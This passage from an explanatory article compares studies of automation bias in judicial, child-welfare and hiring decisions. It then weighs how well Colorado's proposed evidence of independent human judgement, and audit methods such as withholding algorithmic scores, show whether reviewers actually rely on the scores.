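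The participants made hypothetical hiring choices, and the recommendations were simple selections. A current language model can add a fluent argument for each candidate, which might persuade people more or give them something to check. An office that replaces a score with written reasons should therefore repeat its tests.

### Why the results differ

One way to compare the studies is to calculate how many disagreements disappeared when people saw the output:

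| | Agreement without the output | Agreement with it | Disagreements that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County judge | 69.9% | 75.5% | 19% |
| Allegheny call workers, highest-risk referrals | 58% | 71% | 31% |
| Hiring participants, severe bias | about 50% | about 90% | about 80% |

The comparison is rough because the Allegheny figures compare the periods before and after the tool was introduced, and they include the effect of the supervisor rule. Some of those referrals also lacked the label they should have had.

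Part of the gap arises because people in the two studies had different amounts of evidence against the output. Wilson and colleagues deliberately chose work histories of similar quality, so participants gave up little by following the recommendation and had few grounds to object. A call worker who heard an alarming story had good reason to doubt a low score. The hiring experiment shows how a recommendation can settle close cases, and the Allegheny study shows whether people notice clear mistakes. The same office could handle one kind of case well and the other badly.

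The type of task may matter too. According to De-Arteaga's review, most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, such as a fault in an aircraft. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The review also reports that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance, while accountability reduces it. A benefits reviewer checks existing facts, often in a hurry, so courtroom results may understate how much he relies on the system.

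### The evidence that Colorado accepts

Companies can rebut Colorado's presumption of material influence with evidence of independent judgement. Some of that evidence measures independence, but most of it records the conditions that make independence possible.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and expertise | The reviewer could have disagreed | Whether he ever would |
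| Enough time | He was able to read the file | Whether he used the time |
| Review of other substantial information | He looked at more than the output | Whether the output had already shaped his reading |
| A decision against the output | He did not follow it in this case | What happened in the cases where he agreed |
| A judgement recorded before seeing the output | His opinion without it | The influence of earlier steps |

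The first four items come from the adopted rules, as Staney describes them. The time requirement may not be enough, since participants in the hiring experiment had four minutes for five résumés and still followed biased recommendations. A company could also manipulate decisions against the output by encouraging recruiters to override a few scores a month in cases where the override wouldn't affect the outcome.

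Only the last item compares a reviewer's opinion with and without the output, and its place in the rules has been uncertain. In August, the Colorado Department of Law listed a judgement recorded in advance as evidence under Standard 1 but not under Standard 2. Its October draft followed Standard 2 but, according to Crenshaw, accepted "other contemporaneous evidence", which might include a time-stamped provisional decision. Staney's account of the adopted text doesn't mention it.

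Randomly withholding the score from reviewers measures its average effect over many decisions, while the law concerns one applicant. Even if the average effect were close to zero, the score might have decided the case of the person who complained. But an employer that has run such a test can show that its reviewers generally reach the same decisions without the score, which it cannot show with a log of time spent.

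The rules also let a rejected person ask for a human review in which AI "may not assist", although Mondaq reports that the October draft allowed tools that only summarise or organise information. As a further test, an auditor can count how often these reviews reverse the original decision. People who ask for a review aren't typical, so the auditor should add a random sample of rejected people who did not ask, and hide the score and the first decision from their reviewers.
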